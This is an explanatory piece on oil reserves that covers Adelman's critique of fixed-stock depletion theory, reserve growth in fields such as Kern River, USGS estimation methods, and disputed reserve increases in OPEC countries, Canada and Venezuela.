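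The rate of depletion fell in the 1970s, when governments took over low-cost fields from foreign companies. Adelman (1988), in *Mineral depletion, with special reference to petroleum*, argued that owners acting independently would have sharply increased it. He took the decrease as proof that the new owners were restricting output together to keep prices up.

When a large exporter sells another barrel, it lowers the price of all the barrels it already sells, so additional reserves are nearly worthless to it. Adelman estimated that a newly found barrel was worth 1 to 2 cents in Saudi Arabia in 1976 and $3.10 in the United States in 1984. The Saudis had little reason to look for more oil or to hurry to develop what they had. Holding large reserves also cost them little, because a few wells in a giant field can prove a great deal of oil.

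Restraint on current output doesn't explain everything. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that it was leaving OPEC to use more of its oil, according to Zawya's *UAE oil reserves grow by 7bln barrels in 2025*. The country reports 120 billion barrels of reserves and can produce 4.85 million barrels a day. Even if it produced at full capacity, its ratio would be 68 years. This may be partly because earlier restraint also discouraged investment in capacity. Adelman also thought Persian Gulf countries estimated their reserves more generously than American companies would.

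Countries with more oil may also tend to produce a smaller share of it each year, even without a cartel. Pickering's *The oil reserves production relationship* compared extraction with remaining reserves across many countries and found that, outside OPEC, extraction rose less and less steeply as reserves increased.

### Is there a fixed stock?

Adelman explained why reserves get renewed, and he also thought economists were wrong to start from a fixed stock. He criticized the standard theory for that assumption and for its predictions.

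The theory assumes a limited amount of oil, so every barrel used today leaves one fewer for the future. Adelman replied that people will never extract all the oil underground, and that costs and prices determine how much they do extract. Adelman and colleagues called it circular to predict future prices from a fixed stock of oil worth extracting, because the amount worth extracting depends on those prices. In one of their examples, British coal output declined after 1913 and the industry almost disappeared, yet billions of tons remain in the ground because other fuels are cheaper.

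If the stock of a resource is fixed, each remaining unit should become more valuable as the stock shrinks. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling argued that an owner will only leave oil in the ground if waiting is as profitable as selling it and investing the proceeds, so the price minus extraction costs has to rise at the rate of interest. Adelman tested this on American oil from 1948 to 1972. Even a rise of 2% a year above inflation would have added up to 61% over that period, but real prices fell. He also looked at six metals between 1938 and 1990. After inflation, aluminium, lead and iron ore became significantly cheaper and only tin became significantly more expensive. The trends for copper and zinc were borderline.

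Hotelling's rule also implies that if an owner loses nothing by waiting, a barrel of oil in the ground should be worth its full net price, however slowly the field produces. Buyers have actually paid about half that for barrels in the ground, and more for those in fast-producing fields.

Adelman concluded from this that minerals are "inexhaustible". He thought the problem for society was the cost of each addition to reserves. That cost rises with depletion, because companies tend to use the best deposits first, but falls as knowledge grows.

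His case against Hotelling's simple rule is strong, but much of the evidence is compatible with a limited stock. Prices can fall for decades while technology improves faster than deposits deteriorate, then rise when it no longer does. The low value of oil in the ground also has a physical explanation. Falling pressure limits the flow, so an owner can't empty a field at once, and a buyer will pay less for barrels that can't be produced until later. This would be true even if everyone knew exactly how much oil was left.

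In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus doubted that markets could reveal long-run scarcity. He thought that buyers and sellers of oil in the ground looked only a short way ahead and that private investors used interest rates that were too high, so the world would consume its resources too quickly. Adelman and colleagues replied that this worry assumes a fixed stock to be divided between generations, and that buyers of reserves have a strong incentive to forecast well. But in their own data, reserve values between 1946 and 1972 gave no sign of the higher prices to come.

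### Do physical limits still matter?

The Earth contains only so much oil, however reserves are defined. Robert Bradley, who shares Adelman's dislike of the fixed-stock view, accepts in *Resourceship* that minerals are fixed in the natural scientist's sense. Adelman argued that the physical total is both unknown and unimportant, since extraction stops when it costs more than buyers will pay. A draft chapter published by IIED, an environmental research institute, similarly argues that the cost of extracting silver would become prohibitive long before anyone reached the last ounce in the Earth's crust. This is a good reason not to expect the wells to run dry on a particular date, but people who depend on oil would be little better off if oil remained but they couldn't afford it.

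Limits on how fast oil can flow are a more practical concern. The geologist M. King Hubbert fitted a bell-shaped curve to past production and correctly predicted that US output would peak around 1970. Adelman and Lynch accepted the date but asked whether the cause was exhaustion or cheap imports. They also pointed out that his estimates of total recoverable oil were too low. In 1974 he put the American total at 170 billion barrels. By 1997 the country had produced that much and still had 20 billion barrels of proved reserves. He estimated 1,250 billion barrels for the whole world, which by Rystad's count had produced almost 1,600 billion by the end of 2024.

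The limits on flow are real despite Hubbert's errors, and Adelman's own model includes them. In that model, an additional unit of annual output costs twice as much if drilling only drains the same reserves faster as it does if the company can increase its reserves as it drills. Adelman therefore answers the physical objection mainly by arguing that development costs would rise if oil were getting scarce.

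Adelman argued in 1990 that worldwide development costs had been stable since 1955, so oil had not become scarcer. He chose development costs because nobody can measure the cost of finding a barrel until long after the discovery, when the full size of the field is clear. The two costs are linked because a company short of reserves can explore, drill more wells in its old fields or buy reserves from somebody else. If new fields become smaller and deeper, companies will work the old ones harder, and development will cost more there too.

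Adelman's cost test is useful, but it can miss scarcity. Between 1984 and 1992 the cost of developing an American barrel fell from $3.84 to $2.87, but Adelman concluded that American oil had become scarcer, because annual additions to reserves had dropped from 3.8 billion barrels to 1.5 billion. Companies had given up on their worst prospects, which made the remaining ones look cheap. Anyone using the test therefore has to consider the volume added to reserves as well as the cost per barrel.

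The cost data needed to detect scarcity have become harder to find. Adelman and Watkins complained in 2003 that nobody had compiled full American spending on finding and developing oil since 1991. Private estimates fill some of the gap, and Rystad's are less reassuring than the figures Adelman had. According to SweetCrude Reports, Rystad believes that offshore costs have doubled in five years and that new conventional projects will replace less than 30% of production over the next five. Rystad has also cut its estimate of undiscovered oil by 456 billion barrels over the past decade. Some of the cost increase may be due to inflation or expensive drilling rigs, which could reverse. If the increase persists while reserve additions stay low, it would be the kind of evidence that Adelman said would reveal scarcity. He and Lynch wrote that "No law says this must continue forever," referring to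 knowledge staying ahead of depletion.

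## Why do reserve estimates grow in fields already discovered?

Reserve estimates grow because companies drill into more of a field, learn to extract a larger share of its oil and replace cautious early figures with better ones. Between 1966 and 1977 the United States added 19 billion barrels to its reserves, and Adelman found that 17 billion of them were in fields discovered before 1966.

Reserve growth is an increase in a field's estimated total recovery, which is what it has already produced plus its remaining reserves. A field can therefore show growth while its reserves fall. If it starts with reserves of 200 million barrels, produces 50 million and then has reserves of 180 million, its estimated total recovery has grown by 30 million.

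Reserve estimates for many fields do not grow, and for many others they shrink, as Klett, Attanasi and colleagues (2011) point out in *New U.S. Geological Survey Method for the Assessment of Reserve Growth*. The total rises because estimates for some large fields grow a great deal.

### What makes the estimates rise?

Some growth comes from finding more oil in the same field. The Ventura field in California dates from 1919, and companies found seven more reservoirs there between 1922 and 1952, raising the field's estimated total recovery to about 800 million barrels. Tennyson (2005), in *Growth History of Oil Reserves in Major California Oil Fields*, attributes much of the next 200 million to companies injecting water to push out more oil.

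Better methods can also turn known oil into reserves. At South Belridge, another Californian field, geologists had long known of oil in a layer of diatomite, a rock made of the shells of microscopic algae, but it flowed too slowly to be worth producing. In the 1970s engineers learned to fracture the rock. By 1990 the field's estimated total recovery had risen from about 400 million barrels to 1.1 billion.

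It's often hard to tell which cause made an estimate grow. At the Wilmington field near Los Angeles, rapid wartime pumping made the ground sink by about 30 feet in the 1940s. Operators began injecting water in 1953 to stop the sinking, and the water also pushed more oil towards the wells. Because of the injection, the local authorities came to believe that drilling under the sea would be safe, so the field could expand offshore. The estimated total recovery rose from 1.16 billion barrels in 1963 to almost 3 billion in 1966.

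Most of that increase came from the offshore extension. Water injection onshore was supposed to add 500 to 700 million barrels but added only about 300 million. Offshore, companies injected water from the start, and they expect to recover about 40% of the oil there, compared with 26% onshore. At the onshore rate, the 3.8 billion barrels in place offshore would yield about 1 billion barrels instead of 1.5 billion. So roughly a third of the increase attributed to the extension is probably due to a better method.

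Higher oil prices should also raise estimates, partly by helping to pay for expensive methods. Tennyson doubts that prices directly caused the biggest increases in California. Companies began injecting water and steam in the 1950s and 1960s, before oil became expensive, and estimates kept rising in the late 1980s and 1990s, when it was cheap again. But prices may have affected how quickly the methods spread. The new owner of the South Belridge field began redeveloping it in 1979, during an oil price boom.

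Pipelines, like higher prices, can make a known field worth developing. Adelman and Lynch noted that a fifth of British output in 1995 came from fields discovered before 1980 but not developed until after 1990. By then the North Sea had a dense network of pipelines and service bases, which made small fields cheaper to connect.

Delayed development is easy to confuse with growth in a single field. When BP found the Forties field in 1970, it estimated the field at 1.8 billion barrels. By 1995, according to Adelman and Lynch, the "Forties system" had produced 3.6 billion barrels and had 2.8 billion left. But the system included many other fields that companies had connected to it, so the estimate for Forties itself grew by less than these figures suggest.

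The remaining cause is caution in early estimates. Campbell (1997) writes in *Better Understanding Urged For Rapidly Depleting Reserves* that engineers usually start with a fairly conservative recovery factor. Years later, they can estimate total recovery from how fast the wells' output is declining. If the new figure is higher, the recovery factor seems to have improved, even if nobody has changed how the field is run.

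*Reserve growth important to U.S. gas supply*, an article in Oil & Gas Journal, concluded that the causes of reserve growth were so entangled that they had "thus far resisted individual analysis". A partial breakdown is available for California, where known recoverable oil, meaning past production plus proved reserves, rose from 23.8 billion barrels in 1980 to 30.7 billion in 2004. Tennyson, in *Recent and Potential Growth of Known Recoverable Oil in California, U.S.A*, attributes more than 4 billion of the 6.9-billion-barrel increase to heating thick oil underground, mostly with steam.

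### Kern River

Adelman's best-known example of reserve growth is Kern River, a Californian field discovered in 1899. In 1942 it had 54 million barrels of reserves. Over the next 44 years it produced 736 million barrels, and in 1986 it still had 970 million left. Its estimated total recovery had therefore grown by:

736 + 970 − 54 = 1,652 million barrels

Kern River's oil is heavy and thick, so it flows slowly through the rock. Output had been falling gradually for decades when companies began injecting steam in the 1960s. The steam thins the oil by heating it and helps push it towards the wells. Swartz, Knauer and colleagues report in *Kern River Field* that output rose from 19,000 barrels a day in the late 1960s to more than 142,000 in the mid-1980s. Chevron, their employer, estimated that the field originally held more than 3.5 billion barrels of oil.

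The 1942 estimate would have been too low even without steam injection. If Kern River had produced at least 19,000 barrels a day since then, or about 7 million a year, as the gradual decline suggests, it would have used up the estimated 54 million barrels by about 1950. By the time steam injection began, it would have produced roughly three times that amount. The first 100 million barrels or so of growth therefore probably came from an overly cautious estimate or ordinary drilling, and steam accounts for most of the rest.

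Kern River produced its two-billionth barrel in 2007, when output was a little over 80,000 barrels a day. If output fell steadily after 1986, the field produced about 850 million barrels in those 21 years. Working backwards from these figures gives an estimated total recovery of roughly 470 million barrels in 1942 and 2.1 billion in 1986. The estimated recovery factor therefore rose from about 13% of the oil in place to about 60%.

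Even the 1986 estimate of 970 million remaining barrels now looks low. McNaboe and Shotts report in *Horizontal Well Technology Applications for Improved Reservoir Depletion, Kern River Oil Field* that horizontal wells, introduced in 2007, slowed the annual decline in output from about 6% to between 1% and 2%. When they wrote, the field was 114 years old and still producing about 70,000 barrels a day, and it had probably produced more than 970 million barrels since 1986.

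Adelman wrote that the field had not changed but knowledge had, including the detailed local geology that companies learn by drilling. He also called such examples "unusual", and Tennyson's data support this. She studied all 52 Californian fields with an estimated total recovery of more than 100 million barrels. Forty had largely stopped growing 20 to 30 years after discovery, and only 12 kept growing well past that age. Those 12 were mostly very large old fields whose rock and oil suited the new methods, so Kern River is a poor guide to how an average field will grow.

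### Projecting growth from a field's age

Forecasters have usually relied on averages across many fields. J. R. Arrington published the first such method in 1960, using estimates from the Carter Oil company. For fields of a given age, the annual growth factor is:

growth factor = total estimated recovery one year later ÷ total estimated recovery now

Suppose three ten-year-old fields have estimates of 100, 200 and 300 million barrels. A year later the estimates are 130, 180 and 320 million. The total has risen from 600 million to 630 million, so the growth factor is 1.05, even though the estimate for the second field fell by 10%.

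Multiplying the annual growth factors for successive years gives a growth function, which shows how large a field's estimate should be at each age compared with its first estimate. If the factors for the first three years are 1.10, 1.08 and 1.06, a first estimate of 100 million barrels should grow to about 126 million after three years. The factors usually get closer to 1 as fields age, so the function flattens.

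Yu, Wang and Hu (2016), in *Regional reserves growth shows decline in annual rate of increase*, apply the method to a field discovered in 2000 with an estimate of 160 million barrels in 2013. Their function says that a field like this one should have reached 2.2 times its first estimate by 2013 and 3.6 times by 2044. Since the 2013 figure already includes the earlier growth, the forecast for 2044 is:

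160 × 3.6 ÷ 2.2 = 262 million barrels

A field's age matters only because older fields have usually had more wells and equipment. Klett and Gautier (2005), in *Reserve growth in oil fields of the North Sea*, suggest that it may be better to measure age from first production than from discovery, because companies often wait years before developing a field. The growth function also applies the same percentage growth to every field of the same age. According to *United States geological survey's reserve-growth models and their implementation* (2005), the USGS modelled whole populations of fields because individual fields vary so much.

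The choice of growth function matters even for whole populations of fields. In *A new reserve growth model for United States oil and gas fields*, Verma (2005) compared several methods' estimates with actual US reserve growth between 1992 and 1996. The method from the USGS's 1995 national assessment overestimated oil growth by 39.3% and underestimated gas growth by 33.6%. Arrington's original method overestimated oil growth by about 1%, and Verma's modified version was within 0.3%. But Verma adopted the modified version because it did well in those five years, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of a later period would be.

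The USGS later ran a stricter test, using data up to 2000 to predict estimates for 2005. Verma's type of function and a rival both did well. Their forecasts for 2030 were further apart, and we can't tell from a five-year test which is more reliable over 30 years.

### Assessing fields one by one

The USGS changed how it estimates reserve growth in 2011 because a few large fields were distorting the averages. Reserves in most fields grow quickly at first and then more slowly, but in old fields with more than 500 million barrels, growth often speeds up later, as it did at Kern River. An average that includes these fields overstates growth in ordinary ones and can miss the late growth in the large ones.

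Under the new method, the USGS assesses the largest contributors individually and uses growth functions for the rest. For each large field, Klett and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. An assessor estimates a minimum, median and maximum for the oil in place. The minimum should not be lower than what the field has already produced.
2. The assessor estimates a minimum, most likely and maximum value for the field's average recovery factor. These values depend on how far companies have developed the field and on methods already proven there or in similar rock.
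3. A team of USGS scientists reviews the figures and the reasons for them.
4. A computer draws a value from each range 50,000 times, multiplies the two values, and subtracts the recoverable oil already reported (past production plus reserves).

Suppose a field's reported recoverable oil is 250 million barrels. If the computer draws 1,000 million barrels of oil in place and a recovery factor of 35%, recoverable oil is 350 million barrels, or 100 million more than reported. If it draws 900 million barrels and 25%, recoverable oil is 225 million barrels, or 25 million less than reported. The average of these differences across all the draws is the expected growth, and their spread measures how uncertain it is.

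This method is easier to check than a growth function because it includes a reason for each field's growth. It also excludes unproven technology, so it may underestimate growth over several decades. For example, a USGS team using it in 1942 would not have counted the steam injection that later transformed Kern River.

In 2012 the USGS published estimates of reserve growth in discovered fields for the United States and for the rest of the world. The US assessment gives a mean of 32 billion barrels of potential growth in 70 accumulations (fields, reservoirs or groups of reservoirs), excluding federal offshore areas. That is almost as much as the country's proved reserves at the time.

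Klett, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of potential additions to conventional oil and gas resources*, estimate that reserve growth outside the United States could add a mean of 665 billion barrels, about 20 years of world output at the 2015 rate. The estimate covers discovered fields with at least 500 million barrels of oil equivalent (oil and gas combined) in place.

Neither figure forecasts reserves in a particular year. Oil & Gas Journal's *USGS estimates potential conventional reserves growth outside US* (2012) notes that the foreign estimate covers all technically recoverable oil, including oil that is unprofitable to produce. The estimate excludes unconventional formations.

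The foreign estimate is less certain than the American one because the USGS had much less information about fields abroad. According to Yu and colleagues, the USGS took the range of recovery outcomes from 68 American oil accumulations and applied it to foreign fields. They argue that this biases the result, since geology and engineering differ between countries. They also object that the estimate has no timetable. Two of the three researchers worked for China National Petroleum Corporation, and they were proposing their own regional model as an alternative.

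### How did the 2000 forecast perform?

The USGS's World Petroleum Assessment 2000 was the agency's first attempt to quantify worldwide reserve growth, according to *USGS assessment shows 20% climb in oil reserves* (Ahlbrandt, 2001). The assessment used growth patterns from American fields to predict that fields outside the United States would grow by 612 billion barrels between 1996 and 2025. It also predicted 649 billion barrels of new discoveries.

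Timothy Klett and two colleagues checked the forecast in 2005, using data up to the end of 2003, when 27% of the 30-year forecast period had passed. Existing fields had grown by 171 billion barrels, or 28% of the growth forecast for the whole period. New fields had added only 69 billion barrels, or 11% of the amount forecast from discoveries (Klett, Gautier and Ahlbrandt, 2007, *An Evaluation of the USGS World Petroleum Assessment 2000*).

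| Region | Reserve growth, 1996–2003 (billion barrels) | New discoveries, 1996–2003 (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 83.3 | 13.5 |
| Central and South America | 36.5 | 12.1 |
| Former Soviet Union | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 14.1 | 20.3 |
| North America, excluding the US and Canada | 12.4 | 0.7 |
| Europe | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Asia Pacific | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| South Asia | −1.4 | 0.4 |
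| Total | 171.3 | 69.3 |

There are two reasons to be cautious about the oil forecast's apparent accuracy. First, the check assumed that growth would be spread evenly over the 30 years. Growth functions usually flatten, so the first eight years should probably have brought more than 27% of the total. Second, the gas forecast was far off, with 51% of the expected growth arriving in the same eight years, so the method may have been right about oil partly by luck.

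Nearly half of the growth in oil reserves was in the Middle East and North Africa, where it is often hard to tell whether a higher estimate reflects new evidence from the field. Outside that region, existing fields added 88 billion barrels through reserve growth and discoveries added 56 billion. Growth was therefore 1.6 times as large as discoveries, compared with 2.5 times with the region included.

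The published check of the forecast stops in 2003, 22 years before the forecast period ends. The USGS's 2012 estimate of 665 billion barrels can't be used to extend it, because that was a new estimate of future potential, made with a different method and no end date.

### Is the growth real or a result of cautious reporting?

Colin Campbell, a geologist who spent decades in the oil industry, argued that much reserve growth is an "artifact of definition and reporting procedure". If companies start by reporting proved reserves (1P), their figures will rise towards the central estimate (2P), even without better technology.

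In Campbell's clearest example, Britain reported 4.5 billion barrels of proved reserves, while he thought the central estimate was almost three times as high. If he was right, the country could report roughly 8 billion more barrels over the years without any improvement in its prospects.

Campbell and Jean Laherrère, his co-author on a 1995 study of world oil supply, wanted analysts to use central estimates and backdate revisions to the year of discovery. Suppose a company finds a field in 1965, estimates it at 100 million barrels and raises the estimate to 300 million in 1995. Without backdating, analysts would record additions of 100 million barrels in 1965 and 200 million in 1995. Backdating assigns all 300 million to 1965.

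Backdating revisions to the year a field was discovered makes sense for predicting future discoveries. Counting a 200-million-barrel revision made in 1995 as a new discovery would make exploration look more successful than it was. Campbell calculated that the world was finding less than 6 billion barrels a year in the mid-1990s while producing 24 billion, and that discoveries had peaked in the 1960s.

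However, backdating only moves the growth to an earlier year, and the extra 200 million barrels are still available to produce. Backdating also makes recent discoveries look smaller than they may turn out to be, because by 1995 a field found in 1965 has had 30 years of revisions, while one found in 1994 has had hardly any. Adelman and Lynch objected that nobody knows for a long time, if ever, how much oil was found in a given year. USGS's *Global Significance of Reserve Growth* (2005) similarly warns against extrapolating too quickly from "creaming curves", which plot the total oil discovered as exploration proceeds.

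Adelman and Lynch attributed most reserve growth to knowledge and investment, and thought forecasters kept underestimating total recovery because they treated it as a fixed amount. Adelman wrote in *The Real Oil Problem* (2004) that knowing ultimate reserves would first require "ultimate knowledge."

Cautious 1P reporting does not easily explain some of Adelman and Lynch's evidence. In 1978 the oil analyst Richard Nehring published a range of estimates for individual fields that was meant to allow for future growth. By 1996, past production plus reserves had exceeded his highest estimate in 22 of the 39 fields they examined. If his highest estimates had been equivalent to 3P estimates, only about four of the 39 fields should have exceeded them.

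An older example comes from the Persian Gulf, where an expert mission in 1944 estimated 16 billion barrels of proved reserves and 5 billion of probable reserves. Adelman reported that by 1975 the same fields had produced 42 billion barrels, twice the combined estimate, and had 74 billion left. Unreliable government reporting of reserves can't explain the underestimate, because the 42 billion barrels had already been produced. But companies had barely begun to develop the region in 1944, so this example is weak evidence about estimates for mature fields.

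Another of Adelman's Gulf examples is much weaker. At the end of 1984, forecasters gave the region only a 5% chance of ever adding another 199 billion barrels, and reported reserves rose by that much within five years. But Campbell called the increases that OPEC countries announced in the late 1980s "unsubstantiated", so they are not proof that knowledge had grown.

### Do central estimates grow too?

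A good 2P estimate should be about as likely to fall as to rise. If the total across many fields keeps rising, either the estimates were too low or something has changed since, such as technology or prices. The most useful evidence comes from the database that Klett and colleagues used to check the 2000 forecast.

IHS Energy owned the database, which had previously belonged to Petroconsultants, the firm whose records Campbell called authoritative. *A Primer on Reserve Growth* (2011), a weblog post, describes the database's figures as proved plus probable (2P), and Yu and colleagues also refer to 2P reserves when discussing its fields. If that is correct, central estimates grew by 171 billion barrels between 1996 and 2003, and the practice of reporting only proved reserves (1P) can't account for that growth.

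This is strong evidence that reserve growth continues even when everyone uses 2P figures. It is weaker evidence that technology caused the growth, because a database's estimates can also rise when its compilers get better information about old fields. In Europe, where the data are relatively good, estimates grew by only 4.6 billion barrels.

The disagreement is also partly about which oil to count. Campbell analyzed only "conventional" oil, which for him excluded heavy oil and oil produced by enhanced recovery. Kern River's growth came mostly from heavy oil recovered with steam, so his definition excludes it on both grounds. He could therefore maintain that technology added little conventional oil, even though Adelman could point to more than a billion extra barrels from that one field. Adelman's wider definition is more useful for estimating when oil will run out, since refineries can use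 both kinds. Campbell's warning that unconventional oil would be slow and expensive to produce still matters.

Campbell's totals haven't held up well as a limit on all oil. He estimated that the world had discovered 1,620 billion barrels of conventional oil by the end of 1996, had produced 784 billion of them, and would discover another 180 billion. By Rystad's count, the world had produced almost 1,600 billion barrels by the end of 2024. That count includes some oil Campbell deliberately left out, so the comparison doesn't directly test his estimate. Without additions from elsewhere, though, that much production would have nearly exhausted his reserves.

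### Will growth slow down?

Reserve estimates may grow less in newer fields than they did in old ones. Of the six giant fields off the Californian coast, all discovered between 1966 and 1981, three had had their estimates cut by the time of Tennyson's study. At Point Arguello, output fell faster than the operator expected, partly because the oil was in fractured rock that varied greatly from place to place. Tennyson suggests that modern seismic surveys and reservoir tests make companies less likely to underestimate a field at the start. The owners of the old onshore fields made few early attempts to estimate total recovery, so their estimates had more room to rise later.

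Yu and colleagues predict that the world's fields will keep growing, but more slowly. They forecast 610 billion barrels of growth in oil and other liquids between 2014 and 2044, mostly in the Middle East and Latin America. That is 0.71% of the starting estimate each year, compared with the 1.49% they calculate for the USGS's 2000 forecast and the 0.99% for their own 2010 forecast.

Forecast growth fell as a percentage mainly because the starting estimate of recoverable oil almost doubled, from 1,466 billion barrels in the 2000 forecast to 2,851 billion in the new study. In barrels, the 2000 forecast implied growth of 654 billion, only 7% more than the new one. Yu and colleagues also discarded outliers when calculating their growth factors, which could exclude fields that grow as much as Kern River did, along with bad data.

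## When have reserves changed for political or accounting reasons, and when have they shrunk?

The largest disputed increases in oil reserves came from OPEC members in the 1980s, Canada in 2002 and Venezuela by 2011. Without them, the world reserves-to-production ratio (R/P) for 2020 would be about 34 or 35 years instead of 53, only slightly higher than in 1980. But at least some of these barrels are real. Canada's increase came mostly from reclassifying known oil, and an outside audit supports Saudi Arabia's current figure.

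Shell, Germany's coal industry and the forecasters of California's shale oil also had to make large, sudden cuts to their estimates, although the oil and coal in the ground had not changed.

### OPEC's increases in the 1980s

Between 1984 and 1988, five Persian Gulf countries raised their reported reserves by a total of 237 billion barrels. Ali Hussain, a former OPEC researcher, listed the increases in Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (2005). The last column below gives a rough estimate of each country's earlier figure, calculated by subtracting the increase from the level it reported afterwards.

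| Country | Year of increase | Increase (billion barrels) | Later level (billion barrels) | Later level without the increase (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 | 96.5 (1991) | 71 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 | 98.1 (1987) | 34 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 | 92.9 (1986) | 59 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 | 100 (1987) | 72 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 | 261 (1991) | 176 |

Other series give different dates and sizes. Transport Geography's *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses US government data, shows Iraq's reserves rising from 47 to 100 billion barrels in 1988 and puts the Saudi increase in 1990. The changes are huge in every series. World reserves rose from 665 billion barrels in 1980 to 1,012 billion in 1990, and OPEC's share rose from 66% to 77%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Middle East due even greater role in worldwide oil supply*.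 OPEC therefore accounted for about 340 billion of the 347-billion-barrel increase.

New oil can't explain much of the increase in reserves, because it didn't follow any major discovery of new fields, as Campbell and Laherrère pointed out in a 1998 article republished by Resilience as *The End of Cheap Oil*. Higher prices can't explain it either, because oil fell below $10 a barrel in the summer of 1986. The remaining explanations are better knowledge of old fields or a change in what governments chose to report.

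The usual explanation is that OPEC set production quotas according to reserves, so a country with more reserves could sell more oil. *The status of conventional world oil reserves* (Owen, Inderwildi and King, 2010) states, citing the International Energy Agency, that members agreed to set quotas in proportion to reserves. Hussain, who worked in OPEC's economics department until 1986, wrote only that reserves partly determined the quotas.

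OPEC probably never had such a formula. Rafael Sandrea, who ran an engineering company in Caracas, described the negotiations in *OPEC's challenge* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). OPEC first set quotas in 1982 and suspended them in 1986. That year its members studied eight possible criteria, including reserves, production capacity, population and foreign debt, but could not agree. *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (MEES, November 1988) reported that attempts at a "scientific" formula had failed over how much weight to give each factor. The quotas that OPEC adopted in 1993 followed past production.

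But members could have a motive to raise their "book" reserves even without a formula, and Sandrea thought they did so because they expected one. The timing fits this explanation, since 126 billion of the 237 billion barrels appeared in 1986 and 1987, during or just after the study of the eight criteria.

Critics also point out that reported reserves often stayed the same for years afterwards. The UAE reported exactly 98.1 billion barrels every year from 1987 to 1995 while producing 6.7 billion. Kuwait reported 96.5 billion from 1991 to 2002 and produced 7.8 billion. For these figures to be right, each country would have had to add almost exactly as much oil to its reserves each year as it pumped. UKERC (2009), a review of oil data by the UK Energy Research Centre, gives a more mundane explanation: some countries either don't return the surveys or send back last year's number. Annual output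 was also about 1% of stated reserves or less, well within the error of any such estimate. The unchanged figures are good evidence of careless reporting, but weaker evidence that the reserves were exaggerated.

OPEC's capacity to produce oil was also shrinking while its reported reserves grew. One oil consultant said that a study covered in the Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979* directly contradicted the reported increases. If reserves are the expected output of capacity already in place, as Adelman defined them, the decline supports his objection. But demand for OPEC's oil had halved, from 31 million barrels a day to 15.5 million in 1985, so its members had little reason to maintain their wells, however much oil they had.

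### The producers' case

UKERC accepts that some of the producers' increases may have corrected earlier underestimates, though it considers the quota negotiations a likelier cause. Underestimates were possible, since the 1944 estimate for the Gulf had turned out to be several times too small.

An anonymous blog post, Peak Oil Debunked's *How about those anomalous increases in OPEC reserves?* (2006), compares OPEC with countries outside it, which had no quotas to win. According to BP's data, those countries had 232.5 billion barrels of reserves in 1980, produced 376 billion by 2004 and still had 298.2 billion left, so they must have added about 442 billion barrels in 24 years. This shows that reserves can hold up for decades despite heavy production, so a fairly level figure isn't suspicious in itself. The comparison doesn't explain why five neighbours made large one-off increases within five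 years.

Saudi Arabia's official reserves figure has the strongest supporting evidence. In January 2019 the country's energy minister announced the results of the first independent evaluation of its reserves, which took the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton almost two and a half years. The evaluation put proved reserves at about 270 billion barrels, slightly above the official figure. The government stood to gain from a high number because it was preparing to sell shares in its oil company, but the consultants had access to the field data.

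The audit is hard to reconcile with the lower figure of about 176 billion barrels. Saudi Arabia produced about 3 billion barrels a year in the 1990s, and at that rate it would have produced about 90 billion in the 30 years after 1988. If the lower figure had been right and no reserves had been added, about 86 billion would have remained, a third of what the consultants found. Some of the difference could be reserve growth since 1988, so the audit doesn't show whether the government's increase was justified at the time.

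The case for Kuwait's increase is weaker. Kuwait reported reserves of 65 billion barrels in 1980 after producing about 20 billion, so it had found about 85 billion in all, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have*. Adding the 1984 increase of 26 billion to the 1980 figure gives 91 billion, close to the total it had found. Kuwait may have started to report all the oil it had ever found, including what it had already produced. Campbell similarly suspected that OPEC countries weren't deducting production from their reserves.

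A central (2P) estimate of reserves should be higher than a proved (1P) one, but UKERC notes that the IHS Energy database had lower central estimates for Kuwait and the UAE than BP's proved figures. The database's central estimate for Saudi Arabia was higher than BP's proved figure.

### Canada's oil sands

Canada's increase was even more abrupt, and the reason for it was public. In 2002 Oil & Gas Journal's annual survey added 174.8 billion barrels when it began to include Alberta's oil sands, deposits of sand soaked in thick bitumen. OPEC still leaves the sands out and credits Canada with only about 5 billion barrels. Geologists had long known about the deposits, but the oil counted as reserves only once it was judged profitable to extract.

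Other compilers disagreed about how much of the oil sands to count as reserves. UKERC found that BP and the magazine World Oil counted only 21 billion barrels, the part "under active development". Owen and colleagues found that by 2009 estimates for the same sands ranged from 4.9 billion to 172.7 billion barrels.

The narrower count is closer to the usual test for reserves, which requires a firm plan to develop the oil. UKERC could not tell whether the larger figure corresponded to a 1P or a 2P estimate. But Canada now produces about 5 million barrels a day, much of it from the sands, which gives the larger figure some support. BP later adopted the larger figure too. The difference between 21 billion barrels and BP's current count of about 163 billion adds more than four years to the world ratio.

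### Venezuela's 297 billion barrels

Venezuela reported average oil reserves of 77 billion barrels between 1999 and 2003. In January 2011 it announced 297 billion, overtaking Saudi Arabia. Most of the increase was in the Orinoco Belt, a region in eastern Venezuela where the oil is too thick to flow easily into wells.

In the mid-2000s, President Hugo Chávez's government launched a project to measure the oil in the Orinoco Belt and hired Ryder Scott, a Houston firm, which estimated that there were more than 1 trillion barrels in place. The firm never calculated proved reserves. The government did that itself, and Ryder Scott refused to sign off on the result, according to the Associated Press' *Venezuela claims to have 300 billion barrels of oil in the ground*. The firm's president, Herman Acuña, told Garip (2026), in *Venezuela's questionable oil reserve figures give Trump a talking point*,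 that it had publicly clarified at the time that the oil was contingent.

The recovery factor accounted for most of the difference. Brattle's *Venezuelas Hydrocarbons Sector Resource Potential Structural Constraints and Emerging Opportunities* (2026) puts the official figure for the Belt at about 270 billion barrels, which assumes companies can recover at least 20% of the 1.3 trillion in place. Francisco Monaldi, a Venezuelan oil expert at Rice University, told Garip that the country had achieved only 7% to 8%. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press put the Belt's rate at 5% to 8%.

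At 20%: 1,300 × 0.20 = 260 billion barrels

At 8%: 1,300 × 0.08 = 104 billion barrels

At 5%: 1,300 × 0.05 = 65 billion barrels

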